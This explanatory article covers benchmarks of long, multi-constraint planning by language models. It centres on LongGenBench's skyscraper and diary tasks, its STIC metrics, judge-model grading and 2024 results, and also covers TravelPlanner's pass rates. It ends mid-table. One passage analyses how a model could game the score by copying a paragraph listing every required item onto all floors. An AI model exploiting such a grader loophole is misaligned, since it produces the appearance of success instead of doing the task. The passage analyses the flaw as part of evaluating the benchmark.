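# Benchmarks of long, structured planning by language models under many constraints

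## What these tasks ask of a model

Benchmarks of long, structured planning test whether a language model can write a plan with many parts that meets conditions the user sets in advance. The plan may be a menu for every week of a year, a use for every floor of a tower, or a trip timed to the minute. The user specifies some of the content, such as a particular dish in the first week of July, and usually sets limits on the whole plan, such as a budget. The model fills in the rest. A grader then counts how many of the conditions the plan meets.

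A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a passage. Given a prompt, here the user's request, it produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. According to lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025), the model computes how probable each possible next token is, given the prompt and the tokens it has already generated, then adds a token and repeats. Teaching material from Stanford University shows that many tasks can be framed as continuation. For example, if the prompt is a long article followed by "tl;dr", the likely continuation is a summary. A model can write a plan for a 100-floor building the same way, generating each floor after the ones before it, so that 99 entries separate the request from the entry for floor 100.

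A model that writes one token at a time may still look ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku held candidate rhyme words internally well before writing them. When researchers removed that internal signal, the rhyme failed. But *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that internal states carry only limited information about the reasoning steps to come, except on tasks with a very regular structure. Many current models can also plan in writing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before the final answer. Such a model can draft and check a list of what goes on each floor before it starts on floor 1.

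The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a benchmark as a standardised test that compares AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. In a planning benchmark, each task, or test item, is a request for one plan. A plan can run to thousands of words, so people rarely grade it. Instead, ordinary code or a second language model, called a judge model, checks it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI evaluators, warns that automatic grading leads designers to favour whatever a machine can score easily. This largely explains why the tasks below consist mostly of conditions with a yes-or-no answer.

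### A skyscraper and its 14 checks

A typical task, from *LongGenBench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025), is to design a skyscraper with 100 floors and write a separate entry of at least 150 words for each. Floor 11 must have a small art gallery, floors 32 to 39 must house the headquarters of a major company, and there must be a sky garden every 15 floors, starting from floor 30. An unrelated benchmark, also called *LongGenBench* (2024), combines many separate questions into one prompt.

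These three lines show the three kinds of required item that such requests combine. The gallery is a single event, which belongs at one place in the plan. The headquarters is a range event, which must appear at every place along a stretch, and the garden is a periodic event, which comes back at regular intervals. To grade a plan, someone has to unfold the lines into a check set, the list of individual yes-or-no checks that follow from the request:

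| Line of the request | Floors to check | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Art gallery on floor 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Headquarters on floors 32 to 39 | 32, 33, 34, 35, 36, 37, 38, 39 | 8 |
| Sky garden every 15 floors from floor 30 | 30, 45, 60, 75, 90 | 5 |
| Total | | 14 |

Unfolding the instructions into checks is easy, but it has to be done correctly. Both ends of a range count, so floors 32 to 39 give eight checks. The first garden is on floor 30, and the series stops at 90 because the next garden would fall on floor 105. Wu and colleagues read the garden instruction the same way. They print a faulty plan and mark floors 60 and 90 as wrong for having no garden. The model has to do the same arithmetic, explicitly or not, and remember the result until it finishes writing. The 14 checks cover 14 different floors, and the model must also write the other 86, whose contents it can invent.

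The printed request is abridged. Each full item in this benchmark has five single events, one range and one periodic event. *MemoryRewardBench* (2026), which tests models that score other models' outputs, includes a complete example. In it, the user places a spa on floor 41, a martial arts dojo on floor 38, a photography studio on floor 75, a daycare centre on floor 21 and a private investigator's office on floor 35. A research institute takes floors 7 to 11, and a coffee shop must appear every 15 floors from floor 35. The same method gives 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 checks. Two of them are for floor 35, which must hold both the investigator's office and the first coffee shop. Wu and colleagues assign floors at random, so overlaps like this can arise by chance. A model that allows each floor only one purpose will fail one of the two checks.

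### Parts, horizon and constraints

A part is one unit of a plan, such as a floor, a week, a day or a city block. The horizon is how far the plan reaches, and it makes sense to count it in parts or in decisions that depend on one another, not in words. The skyscraper has 100 floors of at least 150 words each, so it needs at least 15,000 words. Raising the minimum to 300 words per floor doubles the required text but leaves the horizon at 100 floors. A skyscraper prompt in *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) sets the two separately, with one blank for the number of floors and another for the words per floor.

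Dependent decisions matter because a short plan can reach a long way. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveGeo*, a benchmark of geographic tasks, reserve the label "long-horizon" for sequences of interdependent decisions. Their example is a three-day trip to Shanghai around a fixed arrival, hotel check-in and check-out, public transport and daily budgets. The itinerary might fit on a page, but a late lunch on the first day can cost the traveller the museum that afternoon. In the skyscraper, what goes on floor 50 hardly limits floor 51 at all. So the building has many parts and few dependencies, and the trip has the reverse. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PlanningBench*, make a related complaint about earlier benchmarks, which often treat the length of a task or its number of requirements as a stand-in for difficulty and so miss how tightly the requirements bind one another. (How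 far ahead a model looks internally while it writes, the subject of the rhyme study, is a separate question that also goes by the name of "horizon".)

A constraint is a condition that the plan must meet and that someone can check, such as "Floor 45 has a sky garden." "The building has character" would need to be defined much more precisely to count as one.

Designers often divide constraints into hard ones, whose violation makes the plan invalid, and soft ones, whose violation only makes it worse. *WorldTravel* (2026), a benchmark of city trips, treats timing as hard. The visitor must arrive in a bookable entry slot, stay within opening hours, spend long enough at each sight and leave time to reach the next. An itinerary that fails any of these requirements counts as infeasible. Adding up ticket prices correctly and picking the hotel that fits the user's wishes are soft constraints, which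 the grader checks only in itineraries that have passed on timing. Designers choose which constraints are hard, and in *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of travel and shopping plans, going over budget can invalidate the whole plan.

The other division is between local and global constraints. A grader can check a local constraint by looking at one part of the plan, but needs the whole plan to check a global one. Zhang and colleagues give filtering hotels by their amenities as an example of a local constraint, and limits on total time and total cost as examples of global ones. All 14 skyscraper checks are local. Even "every 15 floors" is checked with five questions that each need only a single floor. The requirement that there be 100 entries is global. So is the requirement, in the prompt from *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, that every floor have a different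 function, since no one can tell whether floor 80 meets it without knowing the other 99.

A plan can violate a global constraint even when each part looks fine. For example, five reasonably priced hotel nights may together exceed the traveller's budget. A planner cannot always repair this at the end because, as *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) points out about multi-day trips, early choices can leave no feasible option for the later days.

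### Writing a plan and carrying it out

In the skyscraper task, the text is the finished product, and the grader compares it with the written requirements. Other planning tasks involve an agent, which is a language model that works over many steps and calls tools such as a hotel record search or a web browser. An agent can write a plan and then fail to follow it.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often models follow their own plans. They had three models declare a plan and then act on it in four test environments: two for web browsing, one for software repair and one for household tasks in a simulated home. A rule-based program matched the actions against the declared steps and accepted a run only if every step it could score occurred in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. Depending on the model, 12%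 to 45% of runs kept to the plan in three of the environments, and 42% to 68% did in the fourth, a web environment. Models generally kept to longer plans less often than to plans of four or five steps. The models were mid-sized and the agents followed a generic act-and-observe loop, so these percentages should not stand for the best agents of late 2026. But they do show that a good written plan is weak evidence of good execution. A benchmark that scores only the written plan also cannot measure skill in adapting it along the way.

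### From block puzzles to year-long menus

Research on automated planning is much older than language models, and its basic problem is precisely defined. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives a planner an initial state, a goal and a set of permitted actions, and the planner must find a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. Its best-known puzzles involve stacking blocks with a hand that holds one block at a time. If the blue block sits on the orange one and the goal is to have orange on blue, the plan has four steps: unstack blue, put it down, pick up orange, and stack orange on blue. Each action changes which actions are possible next, and a program can run through the steps to confirm that the plan works.

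A second puzzle from the same benchmark shows that a valid plan is not always a good one. GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. It took six actions when four would have been enough, because it used two to move the red block unnecessarily. The checker accepted the plan because the puzzle required only that the goal be reached.

Valmeekam and colleagues chose such artificial puzzles because, they argued, everyday tasks make it hard to tell planning from recall of similar plans in the training text. For the same reason, they also made versions that replace the names with misleading words or random strings. They first released the benchmark in 2022 and published it at a conference in 2023. A later paper, *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), aims to separate the complexity of a problem's structure from how interpretable its wording is.

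In 2024, attention moved from block puzzles to travel. In TravelPlanner, and later ChinaTravel, a model receives a request in ordinary language and plans an itinerary of several days under a budget and other constraints. These tasks look much more like what people want from an assistant, but their constraints are less tightly linked than those of the puzzles. *WorldTravel* criticises both benchmarks because a planner can often satisfy the constraints one at a time.

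*LongGenBench*, from 2025, grew instead out of tests of long text, particularly the "needle in a haystack" test, where a model must find one fact buried in a very long input. Wu and colleagues describe their task as the reverse, in which the model must put the needle in the right place in a long output. Their tasks therefore have many parts and simple conditions, with no database to search or budget to balance. It is debatable whether filling in 100 floors counts as planning in the way the block puzzles do, since the choice for one floor doesn't restrict the choice for the next.

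The 2026 benchmarks mostly add demands that earlier ones left out. Zhang and colleagues require schedules to the minute, with a cost for each item, whereas some earlier travel benchmarks planned only by the day. *WorldTravel* spreads opening hours, prices and sold-out slots over more than 2,000 web pages. Zhao and colleagues generate problems of more than 30 types, from staff rotas to emergency response, and attach a checklist to each. *MA-Bench* (2026) is the least like a puzzle. Its ten scenarios have long packets of documents and no single correct answer, and experts wrote 1,257 grading items, which penalise harmful actions as well as omissions. In *LiveGeo*, the newest of these, the world can change while the agent works. For example, the restaurant it chose for a group dinner may become unavailable before it has finished.

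### Three ways to go wrong

Three failures recur across these different tasks. The simplest is the missed event, where a required item does not appear in its place. In the faulty skyscraper design that Wu and colleagues print, floor 34 should be part of the headquarters but contains a small cinema.

A wrong-period error occurs when a model repeats an item at the wrong interval, or starts at the right interval and then departs from it. In the same building, floor 60 has a watchmaker's studio and floor 90 has a digital marketing centre, though both should have sky gardens.

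Inconsistencies between parts of a plan are harder to catch. The entry for floor 1 might direct visitors to a swimming pool on floor 50, while the entry for floor 50 describes a law firm. Each entry is fine by itself, and the plan could still pass all 14 checks because the user never mentioned a pool.

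## Events placed once, over a range, or at regular intervals

The skyscraper is one of four scenarios in *LongGenBench*, along with a personal diary, a restaurant menu and a city plan. Each scenario has a short and a long version. The diary and the menu cover a year in 52 weekly or 365 daily parts. The skyscraper has 100 or 300 floors, and the city is a grid of 10 by 10 or 19 by 19 blocks, which makes 100 or 361 parts. Wu and colleagues intend the short versions to need about 16,000 tokens of output and the long ones about 32,000.

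### From template to request

Code generates each request by adding seven events (five single, one range, one periodic) to a fixed main prompt. It draws the events from libraries of more than 20 templates per kind and picks the floors, weeks or blocks at random. There are 100 requests for each of the eight versions, or 800 in total. Because the code picks the places, it can generate the check set at the same time. Random placement also means that no model can have memorised the answers, which Kutomanov (2026) acknowledges as a strength in *Instruction Capacity*, an otherwise critical review.

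The city task is in practice a list of blocks, though it looks spatial. The request numbers the blocks from left to right and top to bottom, so block 10 ends the first row and block 11 begins the second, on the opposite side of the city. A shopping district on blocks 8 to 13 would therefore be split in two, but the check set would accept it because a range event only has to appear in consecutive entries.

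The model must also open each part with a specified separator and heading, and close the document with a marker that the plan is complete. To prevent refusals and off-topic replies, Wu and colleagues end the prompt with the heading for floor 1, and the model continues from there. Someone who asks an assistant for a year of menus does not supply the first line of the answer.

### What the judge model decides

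When the model stops writing, a program splits the text at the separators and picks out the parts that occur in the check set. A judge model, Meta's Llama 3.3-70B, then receives one of these parts at a time, never the whole plan, with one question, such as whether the text includes a small art gallery. The prompt contains two worked examples, and the judge writes a short analysis that ends in yes or no. Wu and colleagues labelled 300 cases by hand, and the judge's answers matched all of their labels.

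Three metrics come out of this:

- **Completion rate** is the share of the required parts that the model wrote.
- **STIC-1** (for "specific task instruction completion") is the share of checks passed among the checks that fall in parts the model wrote.
- **STIC-2** is the share of checks passed among all checks, so a check on a missing part counts as failed. It is the benchmark's per-constraint rate, meaning the share of all checks that a model's plans pass.

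The printed formulas for the two STIC scores are imprecise enough to mislead readers. Kutomanov, for example, reads them as counting a range or periodic instruction only if the item appears in every part. But Wu and colleagues add a worked example, adapted from one by a reviewer of the paper, in which each part is credited separately.

The example building has three floors. Floor 1 must have a coffee shop and a reception desk, and every floor must have a washroom, so there are five checks. The model's whole answer puts a coffee shop and a washroom on floor 1 and a washroom on floor 2.

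| Metric | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 2 of 3 floors written | 2/3 |
| STIC-1 | 3 of the 4 checks on floors 1 and 2 passed | 3/4 |
| STIC-2 | 3 of all 5 checks passed | 3/5 |

The model left out the reception desk on a floor it did write, and it never reached the third washroom. STIC-1 counts only the missing desk as an error, while STIC-2 counts both omissions. A large gap between the two scores therefore suggests that the model left parts of the plan unwritten.

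### A final score that counts missing parts twice

Wu and colleagues rank models by a fourth number, the completion rate multiplied by STIC-2. The small building scores 2/3 × 3/5 = 2/5. The missing floor lowers this score twice, because its washroom check fails and because it reduces the completion rate. If the model had added a line putting a storage room on floor 3, the building would still lack the same desk and washroom, but its score would rise to 3/5.

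At full scale, too, STIC-2 equals STIC-1 times the share of checks that fall in written parts. Because the code places events at random, that share is usually close to the completion rate. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, wrote 93.5% of the parts and passed 23.4% of the checks in them. The product is 21.9%, close to its reported STIC-2 of 22.0%. The final score is then roughly STIC-1 times the square of the completion rate, so a model that writes half the plan and gets everything in that half right would score about 25%.

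Still, there is a reason to multiply the completion rate by STIC-2. Wu and colleagues saw models write only the parts named in the request. In the skyscraper with 14 checks, such a model could write 14 floors, pass every check and score 100% on STIC-2. Only its completion rate of 14% would show that 86 floors are missing. Wu and colleagues mention that they might simplify the benchmark by keeping only STIC-2, but it would not detect this shortcut. Reporting the completion rate and STIC-2 side by side avoids both this problem and the one caused by multiplying them.

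### What the models of 2023 and 2024 scored

The main results cover thirteen models. The table gives percentages and orders the models by final score on the short version. A number such as 70B in a model's name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Model | Completion, short | STIC-1, short | STIC-2, short | Final, short | Completion, long | Final, long |
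|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0 | 34.8 | 33.4 | 32.4 | – | – |
| Qwen2-72B | 94.3 | 29.7 | 27.1 | 25.5 | 66.2 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 79.3 | 34.4 | 29.2 | 23.1 | 63.1 | 16.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 83.0 | 34.4 | 27.2 | 22.6 | 60.5 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 93.5 | 23.4 | 22.0 | 20.6 | 77.6 | 16.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.8 | 25.7 | 20.4 | 16.7 | 48.2 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.2 | 42.9 | 24.4 | 15.3 | – | – |
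| Qwen2-7B | 60.0 | 23.3 | 13.5 | 8.1 | 40.0 | 5.0 |
| LongWriter-8B | 46.0 | 32.6 | 14.2 | 6.5 | 34.5 | 3.7 |
| FILM-7B | 36.0 | 22.4 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 37.4 | 4.1 |
| Phi-3.5-8x7B | 26.9 | 46.4 | 11.3 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 0.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 22.9 | 27.6 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 0.2 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 11.3 | 23.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 0.1 |

The two OpenAI models have no long-version scores because they could output at most 16,000 tokens at a time.

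The best model passed a third of its checks, and most passed far fewer. Oddly, GPT-4o finished well behind the smaller GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o often wrote a few sample entries instead of the full plan. In the parts it did write, it placed events more accurately than GPT-4o-mini (42.9% against 34.8%), but the final score doesn't reflect this. If models were ranked by STIC-2 alone, GPT-4o would move from seventh place to fifth, and Llama 3.1-70B would pass Qwen2-72B for second.

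STIC-1 has the opposite fault. It was higher on the long version for all eleven models tested on both, rising from 34.4% to 43.3% for Llama 3.1-70B. Longer plans are surely not easier, so the scores probably rose because most models wrote a smaller share of the long plan, and that share came from the beginning, where they place events best. Phi-3.5 has the highest STIC-1 at both lengths, 46.4% and 62.9%, but it wrote only 7.4% of the parts of the long version.

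None of the metrics accounts for the minimum length per part. The templates in Wu and colleagues' paper specify about 200 words for each week of the diary or menu and 150 for each floor or block, so the four short tasks require about 12,700 words on average. Among runs that completed at least 80% of the parts, the six models with the highest completion rates averaged between 7,300 and 8,900 words. LongWriter-8B, a version of Llama 3.1-8B for long writing, averaged about 11,000. Models that reached floor 100 therefore generally wrote shorter entries than requested, and this did not lower their scores.

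### Why periodic events come last

Wu and colleagues also split the scores by type of event. Models did best on single events, slightly worse on range events, and much worse on periodic ones. One plausible reason is that the request states where a single event goes, while an instruction such as "every four weeks starting from week 10" covers eleven weeks but gives only the first. The model has to work out weeks 14, 18, 22 and so on, either in advance or by keeping count as it writes.

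*IceCache* (2026), a later paper on saving memory during long generation, reports a partly different order. An unmodified Llama 3.1-8B passed 48.8% of range checks, 34.9% of single checks and 13.5% of periodic checks. Periodic events come last by a wide margin in both sources. Perhaps range events are easier to continue once they have begun, because the entry for floor 32 shows the model what belongs on floor 33. Sky gardens lack this help because 14 unrelated floors separate one garden from the next. Neither source tests this explanation.

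Two annotated failures from Wu and colleagues illustrate the pattern. In one, the skyscraper, the art gallery is correctly on floor 11, but the headquarters and the gardens are wrong. Floor 32, the first of the headquarters, combines a photography studio with corporate offices, and the annotators marked it as a failure. That call is debatable, which shows that a yes-or-no question can still have borderline answers.

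The other is the diary of Noah, a photographer. He attends a wellness retreat in Bali in weeks 6 and 7, and from week 10 he should join a running club every five weeks. The retreat appears in both weeks. In weeks 15 and 35, when the club is due, the printed passages describe spring weather and family hikes instead. In week 45 the club is due again, and so is a child's birthday, which the model must place from its date, 6 November. The printed passage mentions neither event, only school routines and evenings at home.

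*LongDPO* (2025) describes a similar case and looks more closely at the cause. In a diary the model had to write, Liam should visit the farmers' market every five weeks from week 10. LongWriter-8B included the visit in week 10 and even wrote that the family now goes every five weeks, but in week 15 it sent him to a botanical garden. The researchers examined the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. While writing week 15, the model gave no notable weight to the words "farmers market". After extra training, a small share of its attention heads (the separate units that do this weighting) focused on those words, and the visit appeared. This is one randomly sampled diary, so it only suggests that a model can miss an event because it doesn't attend to the request at the right moment.

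### The decline after 4,000 tokens

Models placed events well at the start of a plan and worse as they went on. Wu and colleagues report a marked drop after about 4,000 tokens and a further one towards 16,000. They suggest that the attention mechanism tracks information poorly over long stretches of text, and that training contributes because most examples used to teach models to follow instructions are under 200 tokens long.

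Part of the drop may come from the way the requests are built. By the paper's estimate of 1.5 tokens per word, 4,000 tokens is about 2,700 words, which reaches floor 18 of a tower with 150 words per floor, or week 13 of a diary with 200 words per week. In several of the printed examples, the periodic series starts at floor 20, floor 30 or week 10. These plans therefore have mostly single and range events to check early on, and more periodic events, which models find hardest, later. The curves are smoothed and combine all three kinds of event, so they don't show how much of the drop comes from distance and how much from the kind of event. A curve for single events alone would isolate the effect of distance.

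Wu and colleagues also tested whether models that are good at finding facts in a long input do well on this task. Scores on the task had a correlation with scores on RULER, a benchmark of such searches, of 0.51 at 16,000 tokens and 0.66 at 32,000. The comparison covers only five models, too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.51 from zero.

### Gardens on the wrong floors

The published method includes no direct test of how well the metric measures a wrong interval between repeated events. The table therefore applies the grading rule to seven imagined plans for the skyscraper, whose gardens belong on floors 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. The results are inferred from the method, and no model produced the plans.

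| Where the plan puts gardens | Gardens | Checks passed, of 5 | Gardens on other floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 15 floors from floor 30 (correct) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Floors 30 and 45, then no more | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Every 10 floors from floor 30 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Every 14 floors from floor 30 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Every 15 floors from floor 31 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Every 5 floors from floor 30 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Every floor | 100 | 5 | 95 |

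A plan whose gardens start one floor late fails every check, even though it has the right interval and the right number of gardens, while a plan with a garden on every floor passes them all. Most users would surely prefer the late plan. A plan with the wrong interval can pass anywhere from none to all of the checks, depending on how many of the required floors are multiples of that interval. An interval of 10 scores better than one of 14, for example, although 14 is closer to what the user asked for.

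A building with 100 gardens gets a perfect score because the grader checks only what is in the check set. It checks that floor 45 has a garden but not that floor 46 lacks one. A model could write a single paragraph that mentions all seven requested items, copy it onto all 100 floors, and get a perfect final score, since every check would pass and the completion rate would be 100%. There is no sign that any model did this, and nearly all the recorded failures are omissions. But training a model directly on this score would reward it for putting events everywhere.

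A grader could catch extra gardens by also checking the other 95 floors and counting each unwanted garden as an error. This takes many more calls to the judge and needs a clearer request, because "Include a sky garden every 15 floors" does not forbid another on floor 40. The user would have to ask for gardens only on the specified floors. Other events need no such wording. Readers would see a mistake if a diary gave the same person one birthday in July and another in October, but a grader that checked only the July entry would miss it.

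One periodic event in the menu templates is named "Monthly Steak Night" but has an interval of 3, presumably weeks. A model that followed the name and served steak every four weeks would agree with the check set only once every twelve weeks.

The scoring also does not penalize repetition. Wu and colleagues found significant repetition in about 45% of long outputs, even when the dates or places in the prompt varied. Using a setting that makes a model less likely to reuse words had limited success. They also noticed diaries whose activities did not suit the writer's job, and a San Francisco diary in which warm weather lasted into December. The temperatures they expected, 0 to 10 degrees Celsius in winter and 20 to 30 in summer, do not fit San Francisco well either. None of these defects lowers a plan's score as long as the required items are in their places.

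### How far to trust the numbers

Wu and colleagues ran three models on a second version of the prompt, which listed the three kinds of instruction in a different order and ended with a GPT-4 rewrite of the request to generate the plan. Mistral-7B's completion rate fell from 81.8% to 62.3% and LongWriter-8B's from 46.0% to 24.3%, while Qwen2-7B's barely changed, from 60.0% to 57.3%. The ranking by final score stayed the same, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the prompt affects the models' scores but not their order.

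That reading is generous, because Mistral-7B's lead over Qwen2-7B shrank from 4.6 points to 0.8, and Qwen2-7B moved slightly ahead on STIC-2, 16.34% to 16.29%. The test changed the order and the wording together, so it is unclear which change halved LongWriter-8B's output. The results do show that completion rate depends on the prompt as well as the model.

The published figures are also inconsistent. In the main results, Qwen2-7B has a STIC-1 of 23.3% and a STIC-2 of 13.5%, but an appendix that explains the two metrics gives 27.9% and 16.1% for the same model on the same short version. The appendix uses Qwen2-7B as an example of a model that beats Llama 3.1-8B on STIC-1 and loses on STIC-2, but in the main results the two are practically level on STIC-1. The prompt test also has the higher figure for Qwen2-7B. On STIC-2, it gives Mistral-7B 17.4% and LongWriter-8B 9.8%, where the main results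 give 20.4% and 14.2%.

Kutomanov quotes 24.0% for Qwen2-72B on STIC-2, where the published paper has 27.1%, and names a smaller judge, Llama 3.1-8B. The completion rates match everywhere, however, and the preprint of *LongGenBench* went through seven versions between September 2024 and January 2025. The most likely explanation is that the researchers had a larger judge grade the same plans again and left some older figures in the appendix.

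If that is right, changing the judge shifted STIC-2 scores by between −2.6 and +4.4 points, even though the questions are as simple as whether a passage mentions an art gallery. These shifts also weaken the evidence from the hand-labelled test, because Kutomanov reports that the smaller judge had agreed with people on all 300 cases too. A judge with no errors in 300 typical cases should be wrong less than about 1% of the time, and scores from two judges that good could not differ by 4 points. So either the 300 cases were easier than the rest, or something besides the judge changed between versions. In both cases, gaps of two or three points between models in the main table mean little.

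Kutomanov has further objections. Wu and colleagues give no margin of error. Checks from one plan also tend to fail together, since a model that stops at floor 60 fails every later check at once, and this makes the true uncertainty larger than the number of checks suggests. Every request has seven instructions, so the benchmark cannot show how performance changes as a user asks for more. Length is the only load that varies, it has two settings, and the two settings are different tasks, with weekly entries in one and daily entries in the other. (*On Stable Long-Form Generation* varies the number of chapters from 5 to 500, which gives a much finer scale.)

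These objections are sound, but Kutomanov's own experiment, in which GPT-4o mini replaced words in a meaningless text according to a list of rules, gives the benchmark's main finding some support. The model could follow 37 or 38 rules at once and still make 95% of the replacements correctly. In the benchmark, it had seven instructions and passed a third of its checks. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the number of instructions is unlikely to be the problem. One notable difference is that the input to the replacement task contains the word that triggers each rule, while a model designing a tower has to notice as it writes that it has reached floor 75 and that a garden is due.

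### Where the benchmark stands in late 2026

Researchers have continued to use the benchmark, mostly to test new training or memory-saving methods on small models. *LongDPO* is the clearest example. It trains a model to prefer the better of two passages, one stretch of a long text at a time. On the long version, LongWriter-8B's STIC-2 rose from 10.0% to 20.8%. Most of the gain came from the model writing nearly twice as much of the plan, as its completion rate rose from 34.5% to 67.0%. It placed events no better within what it wrote, and STIC-1 slipped from 33.6% to 32.6%. On the short version, STIC-1 rose from 22.6% to 27.6%, so the training may have helped placement a little.

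A LongWriter model based on Qwen2.5-7B had the highest short-version result in that paper. It wrote 98.5% of the parts and reached a STIC-2 of 32.5% after training, which is close to GPT-4o-mini's 33.4% for a small open model. The most recent run, from *IceCache* in April 2026, used Llama 3.1-8B, a model from 2024.

Two benchmarks are called *LongGenBench*, so newer scores reported under that name could come from either one. *LongProc* (2025) lists both and uses subscripts to tell them apart. *Moment-KV* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues for its test but describes the exam questions of the other *LongGenBench*, by Liu, Dong and colleagues, so its scores don't measure how well models place events in a plan.

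A search in December 2026 found no scores on this benchmark for leading models released in 2025 or 2026, so the 2024 results are a poor guide to what such models can do. None of the thirteen models in the table was a reasoning model, the kind that can draft a list of floors before answering.

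## Partial credit and whole-plan success

STIC-2 credits each required item separately, so a tower with 13 of its 14 items in place scores 93%. But an itinerary that meets 13 of 14 conditions may be worthless if the one it misses is the connection to the flight home. Many benchmark designers therefore report a whole-plan success rate, the share of plans that pass every required check, alongside a per-constraint rate like STIC-2.

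Suppose two models each write ten plans, and each plan is scored on ten checks. Model A fails exactly one check in every plan, while Model B passes every check in nine plans and fails all ten in the last.

| | Checks passed | Per-constraint rate | Perfect plans | Whole-plan success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 of 100 | 90% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| Model B | 90 of 100 | 90% | 9 of 10 | 90% |

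If each plan has n checks and the per-constraint rate is r, the whole-plan rate is at most r and at least 1 − n(1 − r), or zero if that number is negative. It is highest when the failures are concentrated in as few plans as possible and lowest when they are spread across as many as possible. With ten checks per plan, a model with a 99% per-constraint rate must get at least 90% of its plans right, while a model with a 90% rate could get anywhere from none to 90% right.

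### What independent errors would predict

The per-constraint rate predicts whole-plan success if each check passes with the same probability p, regardless of the other checks. A plan with n checks then passes them all with probability pⁿ. The skyscraper has 14 checks, so a model that passes each one 95% of the time would complete 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49% of its towers.

| Chance of passing each check | 5 checks | 14 checks | 50 checks |
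|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 59% | 23% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 49% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 87% | 61% |

If a plan must pass 14 independent checks, raising the pass rate per check from 80% to 90% raises whole-plan success from about 4% to 23%, while going from 95% to 99% raises it from about 49% to 87%. A model that improves steadily on individual checks will therefore appear to improve slowly on whole plans for a long time, then quickly.

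Real errors aren't independent. Several failures often have one cause, such as an early stop or a miscounted interval, and some requests are harder than others. Both concentrate failures in fewer plans, as with Model B, which makes whole-plan success higher than pⁿ. Competing conditions have the opposite effect. If the only hotel within the budget has the wrong type of room, every plan fails one check or the other, as with Model A.

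### Where the scoring comes from

Much of the later work on travel planning took its scoring from *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days, covering one, two or three cities. Easy requests come from a single traveller with a budget. Medium ones involve two to eight people and add a condition on the cuisine, room type or house rules. Hard ones have three conditions and may also rule out flights or driving. The benchmark uses 45 requests for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

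An agent uses six tools to search nearly four million records, most of them flights. In the "two-stage" setting, it has to collect the information it needs before it plans. In the "sole-planning" setting, the prompt already contains that information, so the score reflects planning alone.

Each plan faces up to 13 kinds of check. Eight are commonsense constraints, which the user never states:

- every flight, hotel and restaurant exists in the database
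- no key information is missing, such as a night's accommodation
- each day's activities are in that day's city
- the route between cities is reasonable
- no restaurant repeats
- no attraction repeats
- the means of transport fit together, so a traveller who drives does not also fly
- the stay in each hotel meets its minimum number of nights

The other five are the user's conditions on budget, house rules, room type, cuisine and transport. Xie and colleagues call only these five "hard constraints", but a plan fails if it breaks any constraint in either group.

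Each family of constraints has a micro pass rate, calculated per constraint, and a macro pass rate, the share of plans that pass every check in that family. The final pass rate is the share of plans that pass every check in both families, so it cannot exceed either macro rate. A separate measure is how often the agent delivers a plan within 30 steps.

The first results on the test set, in percent, show how far these numbers can diverge:

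| | Plans delivered | Commonsense, micro | Commonsense, macro | User's conditions, micro | User's conditions, macro | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, two-stage | 93.1 | 63.3 | 2.0 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, sole-planning | 100 | 80.6 | 15.2 | 44.3 | 23.1 | 4.4 |
| Simple program that minimises cost | 100 | 72.0 | 0 | 52.4 | 31.8 | 0 |

With all the information in its prompt, GPT-4-Turbo passed four in five commonsense checks, but fewer than one in six of its plans passed all eight. The cost-minimising program met the user's conditions more often than GPT-4-Turbo, but none of its plans passed all eight commonsense checks.

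Xie and colleagues also report pass rates for each type of check, so the independence formula can be tested. Easy requests have nine checks, the eight commonsense ones and the budget. In the sole-planning setting, GPT-4-Turbo's pass rates ranged from 100% for varied attractions to 37.4% for both the budget and minimum stays. Multiplying all nine rates gives 4.9%, while the actual final pass rate was 8.0%. The same calculation for the eight commonsense checks, averaged over the three levels of difficulty, predicts about 12%, compared with the reported 15.2%. Both predictions are roughly the right size but too low, as expected if failures tend to cluster in the same plans.

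### Three systems at about 90%

Models A and B have real counterparts. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) collects the two-stage validation scores of many systems. Three of these systems have almost the same micro rate on commonsense checks.

| System | Commonsense, micro | Commonsense, macro | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAFT | 89.1 | 59.4 | 13.9 |
| LLM-Modulo | 89.2 | 40.6 | 20.6 |
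| llm-rwplanning | 90.0 | 90.0 | 85.0 |

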